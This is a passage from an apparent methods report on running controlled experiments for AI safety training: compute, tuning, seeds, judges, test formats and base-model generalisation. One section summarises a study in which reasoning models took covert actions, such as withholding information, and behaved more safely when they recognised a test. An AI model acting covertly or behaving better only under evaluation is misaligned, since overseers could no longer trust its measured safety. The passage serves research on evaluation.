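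Rejection rates can be higher than that. *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4 for safe but informative answers to harmful questions. GPT-4 refused outright about 75% of the time, so each usable answer took about four attempts.

Methods that use the same number of operations can still take different amounts of time. A model writes one token at a time but can read or train on a whole passage at once, which usually uses the processors more efficiently. Lee and colleagues therefore compared hours on the same hardware. For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, ThinkSafe took 0.45 hours to generate data and 2.6 hours to train, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, took 21.3 hours. ThinkSafe also had a lower mean failure rate (29.65% compared with 37.0%), but GRPO scored slightly higher on reasoning tests.

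The classifier that filtered ThinkSafe's data has 8 billion parameters, over 13 times as many as this small model. By the formulas above, running the classifier on each token once takes 16 billion operations, while training the model on that token three times takes about 11 billion. ThinkSafe's total compute should therefore include the filtering. GRPO's total should also include running the classifier, because it used the classifier's outputs as its reward throughout training.

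The comparison should include the compute used to generate the data when a developer has to produce new data for every model, as with ThinkSafe. That compute matters much less for a published dataset. If ten developers used the text in the example, each one's share of the compute for writing and judging it would be 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

### Computation at answer time

Some safety methods make a model reason longer before it answers, which adds compute to every answer. Generating an extra 1,000 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. After 600,000 answers, the extra reasoning has used as much compute as the training in the example, and a widely used assistant would soon pass that number.

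Researchers should equalise the computation spent on reasoning when they claim that training taught the model better judgment, since longer reasoning might have made the control safer too. They can give both arms the same limit on reasoning tokens, or instruct the control to think about safety at similar length. A low limit may cut the treated model off before it reaches a conclusion, so it helps to test several limits. If longer reasoning is how the method is supposed to work, and the developer is willing to pay for it, the arms need not match, but the researcher should report the extra tokens next to the safety gain.

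Lee and colleagues also trained versions of ThinkSafe on refusals without any reasoning. Without it, the mean failure rate rose from 19.1% to 33.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, for the smallest Qwen3 model. The reasoning evidently mattered for the larger model, but the test doesn't measure how safe a control would be if it reasoned for just as long.

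### Trainable parameters and where a method acts

Many experiments freeze the base model and train a small set of added parameters, usually a low-rank adapter (LoRA). For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, an adapter of rank r adds r(d + k) parameters. For example, a rank-32 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adds about 262,000 parameters, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the original matrix.

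The saving in computation is much smaller. Every token still passes through the whole model, and the training signal still passes back through it. Training skips only the calculation of changes to the frozen weights, which reduces computation from about 6NT to about 4NT. Two arms can therefore have equal trainable parameters but very different training computation, or vice versa. Equalising trainable parameters makes sense when the claim is about how a method arranges them, because a larger adapter might have done as well without the new arrangement.

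Two methods with equal totals can also differ in where they act. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, studied this with methods that alter a model's internal activity as it runs, without training. One approach switches off selected features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activity into many parts, few of which are active at once. The older approach, dense steering, pushes the activity along a single direction. Supporters of the sparse approach hope it can control safety behaviour while disturbing the model less. Luo and colleagues tested how strongly each method affected Gemma-2-9B's refusal of harmful requests.

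They first compared settings at which the two methods had about the same effect. As expected from this matching, the differences in effect were within 1.5 percentage points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparing how much general ability each method preserved was more informative. The sparse method preserved slightly more than the other method at a moderate effect but less at a stronger one.

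Luo and colleagues next matched the total size of the disturbance. The sparse method now had the larger effect, by 7 to 10 points, but it acted on one layer of the network, while dense steering spread the same total over all of them. When both acted on the same layer, dense steering had the larger effect, by 3 to 29 points. A second automatic judge confirmed the reversal. The sparse method also had a large advantage over all-layer steering in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but they did not run the same-layer comparison on those models, so that advantage may also come from the difference in layers.

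A control can match the tested method in computation and parameters and still be a poor control. Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained a separate adapter on harmful answers in each of several categories of harm. They then froze these adapters and used 800 safe answers to train a router, which picks two adapters to combine for each token at each layer. They propose that harmful answers contain detailed knowledge that the router can use safely. The table gives results for Mistral-7B on four categories of harmful questions, with informativeness rated from 1 to 10 for the safe answers only.

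| Version | Training data | Safe answers | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | None | 16.1% | 5.4 |
| One adapter, matched in computation | Harmful and safe, pooled | 9.5% | 5.8 |
| One adapter, matched in parameters | Harmful and safe, pooled | 9.2% | 5.8 |
| One ordinary adapter | 800 safe answers | 17.5% | 1.9 |
| Four routed adapters | 800 safe answers | 73.1% | 7.6 |
| Four routed adapters, the full method | Harmful, then 800 safe answers | 83.5% | 7.5 |

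The full method beats the two matched adapters by 74 points, but this gap is weak evidence about routing. Each category had more than 10,000 harmful answers, so the 800 safe ones made up at most about 2% of the pooled data. A model that imitates such data will mostly learn to give harmful answers, and both controls ended up less safe than the untouched model. Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful data overwhelmed the safe examples. Their method avoids this by training on the safe answers separately and last. A fairer control would train one adapter on the same data in the same two stages, or give the safe examples much more weight.

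The routed adapters trained only on safe answers are a better comparison because they have the same structure as the full method and use the same 800 safe answers. The full method beats them by about 10 points, but that gap may partly come from extra training, since the full method also learned from tens of thousands of harmful examples.

Trained on the same 800 safe answers, routed adapters reached 73.1% and an ordinary adapter only 17.5%, and the ordinary adapter's few safe replies were mostly irrelevant. Hashemzadeh and colleagues attribute its low score to the narrow training data, but the routed adapters had the same data. Routing may help enormously, or the ordinary adapter may have had unsuitable training settings. Hashemzadeh and colleagues describe a search for settings for their own method's adapters and router.

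### Tuning effort

Every training run depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Researchers usually try many settings for their own method because they want it to work, but they have less reason to tune the baseline and may leave it at its default settings.

This alone can produce an apparent gain. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a randomly chosen setting gives either one a safety score anywhere between 60 and 80 with equal probability. The expected best score from n settings is

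60 + 20 × n/(n + 1)

Trying one setting gives an expected score of 70, and taking the best of nine gives 78. A researcher who tries nine settings for the new method and one for the baseline should expect a lead of 8 points when the true difference is zero. If the baseline got four tries, its expected best would be 76 and the lead would shrink to 2 points, so even a short search for the baseline removes most of the false lead.

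Giving both arms identical settings doesn't solve it, because the settings may suit only one of them. Here is an invented example:

| Learning rate | Control | With the method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| High | 70 | 82 | 12 |

A researcher who trains both the method and the control at the high rate, where the method works best, will report a gain of 12 points. Comparing each arm at its own best rate gives a gain of 2 points. These settings are part of the recipe r, so the first comparison measures the method's effect under one recipe, and the second measures the gap between the best recipe with the method and the best recipe without it.

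Uneven tuning does not always matter this much. It hardly changed the adjusted MMLU gap that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured, but someone has to run the check for readers to know whether it matters.

*Show Your Work* (Dodge and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting results as a curve. For each number of trials n, the curve gives the expected score of the best of n models on validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing settings. The paper shows that the best-scoring model can change with the budget. It also uses the curves to estimate how much searching for settings earlier papers had done. In one case the baselines had too small a budget, and in another the researchers had used about 18 days of processor time without reporting it.

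The curve's values depend on whether the calculation can draw the same trial twice. Suppose three trials scored 70, 76 and 82. The three possible pairs have best scores of 76, 82 and 82, so the expected best of two is 80. If repeats are allowed, it drops to 78.7, because drawing the same trial again cannot improve the best score. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the original estimator is biased and tends to underestimate, and derives an unbiased replacement. Researchers can still use the curve, but they should calculate it with the corrected formula and run more trials than the largest n they report.

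Choosing the setting with the highest safety score may select a model that refuses nearly everything. The researcher should set a selection rule beforehand, such as choosing the safest model that refuses no more than 5% of harmless requests, and apply it to both arms. The prompts used to choose settings must also be separate from those in the final test. Otherwise, the arm with more trials has more chances to fit the test, in addition to the extra chances it already has of a lucky training seed.

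In the earlier example, tuning with nine full training runs would take 86.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, over five times as many as writing and judging the data, which the researcher does only once. Trying the settings on a tenth of the data would take less compute than one full run, although the best setting for a short run may not be the best for a long one.

### Equal cost or each method at its best

A researcher can give both methods the same total budget or let each use whatever settings suit it best. The two comparisons can favour different methods, as in this invented case:

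| Total budget | Safety score, method A | Safety score, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 70 | 60 |
| 4 units | 78 | 76 |
| 16 units | 80 | 86 |

When both methods use the same number of units, Method A is better at one or four units and Method B is better at 16.

Giving each method the same total budget prevents one from looking better only because it received more resources. It also matches the choice most developers face, which is how to use a limited budget. However, the result may hold only at the chosen budget, because a method that needs few resources but stops improving early will look good in a small experiment.

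Comparing methods at their best makes sense when safety matters more than the resources needed to achieve it. Post-training can be a small part of a model's total training time, as it was for Olmo 3, so a developer might gladly double the resources spent on a safety method if it worked better. But it is hard to know when a method has reached its best. Lee and colleagues used each rival's original settings to test it as its makers had intended, but SafePath's failure rate fell by almost half when they gave it more data, with almost no change in its reasoning scores. A method's original settings may be far from the best for another model.

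The most useful report gives safety scores for both methods at several total budgets, with the same number of settings tried for each method. If one method leads at every budget, it wins whether the methods are compared at equal budgets or each at its best. If the lead changes, the researcher should report the budget at which it does. A researcher who can run only one comparison and wants to attribute a gain to a method should give both methods the same total budget, including the search for settings, because it is much harder to check that both are at their best.

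## Measuring the difference and testing it on other base models

After training both arms, the researcher tests them on the same prompts and subtracts one score from the other. Repeating the experiment would give a somewhat different result, because training involves chance and the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible prompts. The researcher needs to know how large this variation is before crediting the method with the difference.

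### The error in a difference

Let s be the standard deviation of one arm's safety score across training seeds, and k the number of seeds trained for each arm. For each of n prompts, subtract the control's score from the treated version's, and let d be the standard deviation of these differences. If the two sources of variation are independent,

standard error = √(2s²/k + d²/n)

The 2 is there because both arms vary between seeds. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference.

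Suppose a method turns an unsafe answer into a safe one on 13.5% of prompts and does the reverse on 3.5%. The gain is 10 points, and d is 40 points. If s is 2 points, the interval depends on the size of the experiment as follows.

| Seeds per arm | Prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | ±7.2 points |
| 1 | 1,200 | ±6.0 points |
| 4 | 300 | ±5.3 points |
| 4 | 1,200 | ±3.6 points |

With one seed per arm, even an unlimited supply of prompts would leave an interval of ±5.5 points.

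A researcher with one seed per arm also can't estimate s, because the two runs differ both in method and by chance. An interval calculated from the 300 prompts alone would be ±4.5 points instead of ±7.2, so a gain of 6 points would wrongly look significant. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that made this mistake. Its error bar of ±3.4 points covered only the choice of 1,000 test questions. When the researchers repeated one recipe with new seeds, the variation from training was roughly twice as large.

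The formula compares the arms prompt by prompt, which usually gives a smaller error than comparing two separate averages. In the example, the control answers 80% of prompts safely and the treated version 90%. Calculating d as if these results came from unrelated sets of prompts would raise it from 40 to 50 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation where practical, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions.

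Benchmarks can also contain fewer independent prompts than they appear to. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) used 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. If a method teaches a model to resist one template, results on many of those prompts will improve together. The researcher should then use clustered standard errors, as in a regression that includes several models from the same family.

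### What a repeat has to repeat

Testing one model several times is much easier than training it several times, but it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) separates training seeds, which produce different models, from evaluation seeds, which produce different answers from the same model. Models trained with its method on three different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a spread that retesting the first model would not have revealed.

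Evaluation seeds still matter when a benchmark is small. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested models five times on 100 attack prompts, and their safety rates had standard deviations of up to 4.8 points without any retraining. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained and tested one configuration twice, and the refusal rate was 20% in one run and 40% in the other. The test had only ten prompts, so the runs differed by two refusals.

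Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary instructions with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds, although some of that range came from random sampling of the answers. The image generators that Friedrich and colleagues retrained differed by at most 0.4 points between seeds. Because the variation between seeds differs so much across experiments, a researcher can't reuse s from someone else's.

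The right value of s also depends on the branch point. Chang and colleagues took base models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three pretraining seeds for each. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models complied with jailbreaks, the pretraining seed for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%.

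An experiment that branches at post-training is affected only by the post-training seed. One that branches before pretraining is also affected by the pretraining seed, and the two seeds together account for 51% of the variance. The standard deviation due to seeds would be about 1.6 times as large in the second experiment, although the estimates behind this figure are very uncertain.

Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score changes between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Large changes are a useful warning, but small ones don't show that another run would reach a similar score.

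### Faults that a shared base model does not remove

If a judge makes more mistakes on one arm than the other, the comparison can be biased, and adding seeds and prompts won't remove the bias. Suppose both arms give harmful answers to 20% of prompts, but the treated model has learned to begin those answers with a warning. If the judge misses 40% of the treated model's harmful answers and only 10% of the control's, the measured rates will be 12% for the treated model and 18% for the control. The method will appear to have lowered the rate of harmful answers by 6 points when it has only changed their style.

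*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that the scoring rule could change a study's conclusions. A classifier based on refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings, because it misclassified wordy reasoning as partial compliance.

Researchers usually check an automated judge by having people grade a sample of answers without knowing which arm produced them. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, did this for 100 answers that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, had labeled unsafe and 100 that it had labeled safe. The judge's labels matched the human grades 93% of the time. In 13 of the 14 mismatches, the judge had labeled an unsafe answer safe, so the researchers conclude that their method's measured gain is, if anything, too small.

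That follows if the judge misses the same share of harmful answers in every arm. But in the sample, 13% of the answers the judge called safe were harmful. If that percentage is instead the same in every arm, correcting for it reduces the average gain from 13.6 points to 11.7. Error counts for each arm would show which correction is right.

Over-refusal can also look like a safety gain. A method that makes a model refuse an extra 10% of all requests at random will lower a 20% rate of harmful answers to 18% without improving the model's judgement. A test on harmless prompts will detect over-refusal only if some of the prompts are difficult enough. Kumar and colleagues report over-refusal of at most 0.3% for both arms on two of their three models, using XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous. This rules out indiscriminate refusal in those two models, but a harder set might show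 a difference between the arms.

Scores near zero can also hide differences between the arms. If neither arm gives a harmful answer to any of 300 prompts, either could still have a true rate of up to about 1%. Researchers can use harder prompts, but they shouldn't simply pick the ones that drew harmful answers from the control. Some of those will have succeeded by luck, so the treated version would look better on them even if the method did nothing. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by using half of each model's answers to find the tenth of prompts that worked best against it, and the other half to measure the success rate.

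### The format of the questions

Gringras tested five models on 220 questions, once as multiple choice and once with the options removed. All of the models date from February 2026 or earlier. In the safety rows of this table, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
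| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual questions about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The differences reflect a change in scoring as well as wording, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model graded the open-ended ones. Extraction can also be fragile. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post from the same project, reported a BBQ difference of 16.2 points, which was later corrected. The open-ended score has stayed at 99.2% since then, so the correction came entirely from the multiple-choice score.

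A change of test format cancels out of a fixed-base comparison only if it shifts both arms' scores equally, and models can react to it very differently. On sycophancy, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 32.9 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by only 2.9, which turned GPT-5.2's 15-point lead into a 15-point deficit. Two versions of one base model are more alike than these two models, but a method that trains mostly on one format could still produce a gain that disappears in the other.

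The software around a model can change the test format without the tester noticing. Gringras also ran six models inside scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to complete one task. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a task into parts and then combines the results, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. This scaffold usually left the answer options out of the parts. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models retested, and none of it for Llama 4.

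The average also masked opposite effects on sycophancy, where the same scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer whose product uses a scaffold should therefore test both arms with that scaffold.

### A model that recognises the test

A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. This was a central difficulty in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written principles against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from a user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

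The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and did so more after the training. To find out whether this affected the models' behavior, the researchers changed the reasoning. Making a model more aware of the test lowered its rate of covert actions, and making it less aware raised the rate, so the researchers couldn't rule out awareness as a partial cause of the improvement.

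The reduction is probably too large to be due to chance, but a deployed model that sees no sign of a test might improve by less. These figures also compare each model with itself before the training. A control arm trained for as long on unrelated tasks would show the effect of extra training, including whether that alone raised awareness.

### The effect on other base models

Even a perfectly measured effect applies only to the base model in the experiment. The effect on base model b can be written as

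effect on b = m + u

where m is the average effect over a stated set of base models and u is the amount by which b departs from that average. If the measured effect is 10 points, m could be 12 and u −2, or m could be 2 and u 8. More seeds and prompts would only give a more precise estimate of the sum. One base model also provides no information about v, the standard deviation of u across base models, so the researcher can't say how far the next result is likely to differ.

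A researcher who wants to estimate m should usually add base models before adding seeds. Leaving aside variation between prompts, an experiment with B base models and k seeds per arm on each has

standard error of m = √(v²/B + 2s²/(Bk))

Suppose v is 9 points, s is 2 points, and there is enough compute to train 12 treated versions and 12 controls. Training four seeds per arm on each of three base models would give a standard error of 5.3 points. Training one seed per arm on each of 12 base models would reduce it to 2.7 points, and a second seed on a few of them would still allow s to be estimated.

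The base models should also be reasonably unrelated. Zhao and colleagues' safety mid-training worked on three sizes of Qwen3, but one developer built all three.

Chang and colleagues show that even base models with the same training data can have different weaknesses. They measured how often each model complied with each jailbreak, then correlated these rates between models. The correlation was 0.984 for two models with the same base, 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and 0.779 when the data differed as well. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

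All of these models had the same safety training, so the study measures how their remaining weaknesses differ, not how much the training helped each one. Still, its results give researchers a practical reason to search for attacks separately on each base model. If they reuse attacks developed on one model, the safety training could look more effective on another only because the attacks suit that model less well.

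### One method on three models, with and without earlier safety training

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on three models from different developers. The method changes the order in which direct preference optimisation uses its training examples, which each pair a safe answer with an unsafe one. The model first answers each prompt, and if its answer resembles the safe one more than the unsafe one, the pair counts as easy. Training then runs in three stages from easy to hard, with harder pairs gradually added within each stage. The control used the same settings and the same data in random order, with the same number of training steps except on Yi-1.5-9B.

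The main experiment started from "abliterated" models, released assistants with their refusals removed. Kumar and colleagues trained three seeds per arm and averaged the results over three benchmarks of harmful requests. They then repeated the comparison, with one run per arm, on the original releases, which still had their developers' safety training. Gains in this table are percentage-point reductions in harmful answers.

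| Model | Harmful answers, control | Gain | Share of harmful answers removed | Gain on original release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 22.2% | 8.2 | 37% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.1% | 24.8 | 65% | 0.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10.3% | 7.7 | 75% | 0.8 |

The abliterated models gained 13.6 points on average, but Qwen3 gained about three times as much as the others. Variation between seeds explains little of this difference. Even if each seed raised or lowered all three benchmarks together, the standard error would be about 5 points for Qwen3 and less than 2 for the other models. A repeat with a larger training set and one run per arm also gave a much larger gain on Qwen3 (35.3 points) than on LLaMA-3 (6.6).

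Three models that differ this much are too few to estimate an average precisely. If they were a random sample of similar models, the 95% interval for m would run from about −11 to 38 points. All three models improved, which is more encouraging than the interval alone. But a developer with a fourth model has little basis for expecting a gain of 13.6 points.

Part of the variation comes from measuring the effect in percentage points, because the control left more harmful answers to remove on Qwen3 than on Yi-1.5. The method removed the largest share of harmful answers on Yi-1.5 and the smallest on LLaMA-3. Researchers should report both measures, because an effect may vary widely across models on one measure and less on the other.

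The choice between two simpler versions of the method also depends on the model. One presents the examples in a fixed order from easy to hard. The other draws at random from a pool that gradually admits harder examples. On LLaMA-3, the rates of harmful answers were similar, about 17% with the fixed order and 18% with the growing pool, so results from that model alone give no reason to prefer the pool. On Qwen3, the rates were about 34% with the fixed order and 19% with the pool.

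On the original releases, the gains nearly vanish, and Qwen3 goes from the largest gain to the smallest. The control was already at 0.3% or below on five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, so the new method had almost no room to improve there. The largest change was on LLaMA-3, where harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. If results varied across seeds as much as they did for the abliterated version, the 95% interval around that difference would be about ±5 points with one run per arm. The variation may be smaller at such low rates, but nobody measured it.

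Kumar and colleagues read these results as confirmation that their method transfers to models with existing safety training. The results offer some support, since no combination got worse, but the benchmarks were too easy to measure how much the method helps. The main experiment used a harder test, in which the researchers forced models to begin with the opening words of a harmful answer. Under this attack, Qwen3's rate of harmful answers fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. Running the same attack on the original releases would be more informative.

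### A training effect that one model family supplied

Research on mathematical reasoning provides a clearer example of an effect that depended on the base model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Uninformative rewards like this often produced no gain in Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

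Most of the improvement on the Qwen model therefore didn't require information about which answers were right. Researchers disagree about why. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to test questions in the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorised shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the effect to how the training algorithm limits each update, which can make a model's answers less varied. Its researchers used training data that they believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen.

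However this dispute is resolved, someone who had tested a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math could have credited it with a gain that random rewards would also have produced. A safety study can include the same control by shuffling the reward scores among the answers. If a model trained on the shuffled scores becomes nearly as safe as one trained on the original scores, the safety information in the reward probably contributed little to the gain. Repeating both runs on another model family would show whether that conclusion holds more widely.

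### Larger models and later training

Kumar and colleagues also varied model size within the Qwen3 family. Their method's rate of harmful answers was lower than the control's by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. The gap widened because the control became less safe as the models grew, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as an advantage that grows with scale. With their method, between 2% and 8% of answers were harmful at every size.

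Every size used the same training settings, which may have suited the control less well on larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model also had its refusals removed by a different developer than the two smaller ones. The trend comes from one seed at each size, so it is a reason to test a larger model but not enough to predict the result.

A single run can also be misleading at a given model size. In this test, Qwen3-8B with the method gave harmful answers to 0.4% of AdvBench prompts, while the average over three seeds in the main experiment was 9.7%. The two experiments used slightly different amounts of training data, so the difference in seeds may not explain the whole discrepancy.

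Many users fine-tune a model after its release, so a developer may care most about how much of the difference remains afterwards. To measure this, the researcher gives both arms the same further training and divides the new difference by the original one. About 70% of the difference between Friedrich and colleagues' cleanest and most contaminated image generators remained.

That percentage depends on the later data. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on two collections of harmless instructions with answers written by others, and it became much more likely to fulfil harmful requests. When they trained it on its own answers to the same instructions, the increase was far smaller. A safety method could therefore appear durable in a test that used the model's own text and fail when a customer trained the model on company documents. The researcher should try several kinds of later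 data, with more than one seed for each, because the 9-point range across Fraser and colleagues' runs came from this later training.

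## Checking one design against the other

Researchers can check a comparison of released models by running a controlled experiment on the same question. If the results agree, researchers have some reason to trust similar comparisons where the experiment is too expensive to run. If they disagree, other differences between the released models may have distorted the comparison, or the safety method may affect those models differently from the ones in the experiment.

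### The origin of the test

Economists call this a within-study comparison. The best-known early example is LaLonde (1986), *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*. LaLonde studied a 1970s US programme that gave disadvantaged workers a job for 9 to 18 months. Administrators picked participants at random from the qualified applicants, so the rest formed a proper control group. The programme raised later annual earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men.

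LaLonde then set the control group aside and compared the trainees with people in national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have done. He used regression to adjust for differences between the groups. For men, adjusting for age, schooling and race gave estimates of −$8,067 and −$4,416 with the two largest comparison groups. Adding earlier earnings and everything else the surveys recorded brought the estimates closer to the experimental result, but they still ranged from −$1,228 to $1,466.

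One of the estimates for women, $870, came within $19 of the experimental result, but only by luck. The same adjustment left a gap of about $1,500 between the two groups' earnings before the programme began, when it could not have had any effect.

Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed these data with newer methods and concluded that non-experimental methods can sometimes reproduce an experiment's results. When they restricted the data to comparable people, several modern methods gave similar estimates. But the methods also tended to find an "effect" on earnings from before the programme, so their agreement did not show that they were right.

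### Two pairs of OpenAI models

Yuan and colleagues' study of safe-completion training, which rewards answers for being both safe and helpful, allows a similar check. In their controlled pair, one model had safe-completion training and the other had the same amount of the older refusal training, both in a setup like that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The production pair is o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training and many other changes.

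Human reviewers judged both pairs on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people looked at each pair of answers without knowing which model had written them or seeing OpenAI's content policy. They rated safety from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted 2 or 3 as safe.

| Human judgement | Controlled pair, refusal training | Controlled pair, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
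| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average safety rating | 2.513 | 2.573 | 2.461 | 2.589 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Safe completions lead on helpfulness by similar margins in the two pairs, 23 and 24 percentage points. The safety gain is larger in production, where the share of safe answers rises by 5 points, compared with 3 in the controlled pair. Clearly unsafe answers fall by 50% in production and 33% in the controlled pair.

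The two comparisons differed more when scored by the automatic grader. On prompts with openly malicious intent, the controlled pair scored about the same on safety, while GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by 10 points. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the controlled pair again scored about the same on safety, although safe completions were more helpful by about half a point on a four-point scale. In production, GPT-5 Thinking was both substantially safer and more helpful than o3. Of its unsafe biology answers, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

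Chance variation in the human ratings probably does not explain the whole disagreement. The average rating rose by 0.060 in the controlled pair and 0.128 in production, a difference of 0.068. The published standard errors give a 95% interval of about 0.030 to 0.105 for that difference. A correct interval would probably be wider, because the standard errors don't include variation between training runs and are calculated as if different reviewers' ratings of the same answer were independent.

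### Why the production gain might be larger

Let o stand for o3's base model and the rest of its recipe, and g for GPT-5's. With 1 for safe completions and 0 for refusal training, the production gain is

S(g, 1) − S(o, 0) = [S(g, 1) − S(g, 0)] + [S(g, 0) − S(o, 0)]

The first bracket is the method's effect on GPT-5. The second is the effect OpenAI's other changes would have had with the old safety training. Both contain S(g, 0), the score of a GPT-5 with refusal training, but Yuan and colleagues don't report such a model.

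Subtracting one gain from the other attributes 3 of the 5 points to the method and 2 to the other changes, which assumes that the method helps GPT-5 exactly as much as it helped the model in the experiment. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method is especially well suited to stronger models, in which case it could account for all 5 points, or even more. For example, if a GPT-5 with refusal training would have scored 83 because it could write more detailed dangerous answers, the method's effect would be 7 points and the other changes would have lowered the score by 2.

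Here are two possibilities that fit both measured scores, in percentages of safe answers. The two middle rows are invented.

| Version | Other changes made GPT-5 safer | The method works better on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with refusal training (measured) | 85 | 85 |
| o3 with safe completions | 88 | 88 |
| GPT-5 with refusal training | 87 | 85 |
| GPT-5 with safe completions (measured) | 90 | 90 |

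Training the two missing versions would show which case is correct, using the same four-version layout that divides credit between two components. The method adds 3 points to both models in the first case, but 3 to o3 and 5 to GPT-5 in the second. If OpenAI could train only one of the missing versions, GPT-5 with refusal training would be more useful because it would show the method's effect on GPT-5. The method is applied in post-training, so OpenAI could start from the base model it already has.

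Without those versions, the existing results offer some hints. Reviewers rated o3 0.052 below the controlled model with refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking 0.016 above the controlled model with safe completions, a difference small enough to be chance. O3's low starting point therefore accounts for about three quarters of the extra gain in the average rating. Perhaps safe-completion training brings different models to about the same level, and so helps most where the old training had worked worst. If so, the extra gain could occur even if stronger models don't learn the method better. However, reviewers saw the two answers in each pair side by side, so ratings from different pairs may not be fully comparable.

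The results on malicious prompts give more reason to suspect that the other changes contributed. Yuan and colleagues developed safe completions because refusal training failed on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. They consider refusal training effective against openly malicious requests. The controlled result fits this reasoning, since safety improved on dual-use prompts and didn't clearly change on malicious ones. The reasoning doesn't explain the 10-point production gain on malicious prompts. GPT-5 may have had more safety training than o3, a difference the controlled experiment ruled out for its own pair of models.

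OpenAI also revised its policy on illicit behaviour when it developed the method. If the automatic grader applied the new policy, o3 may have lost points for following the old one. This could explain part of the gain on the automatic tests, but not the human ratings.

These results compare two pairs of models and do not test a cross-model regression. Two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, are too few to estimate how safety changes with capability and adjust for it. The study is therefore a check on the common practice of crediting a method with the difference between two releases. To test a regression, researchers would need many released models, some trained with safe completions and some without, and a controlled experiment scored on the same prompts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues came closer to this for capability when they fine-tuned the models in their own regression.

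### When the experiment gives the smaller answer

The comparison of released models may still be right when the two designs disagree. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated a much larger disagreement about capability. Ho and colleagues (2024) had analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that, because of better algorithms, training a model to a given level of performance took 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012.

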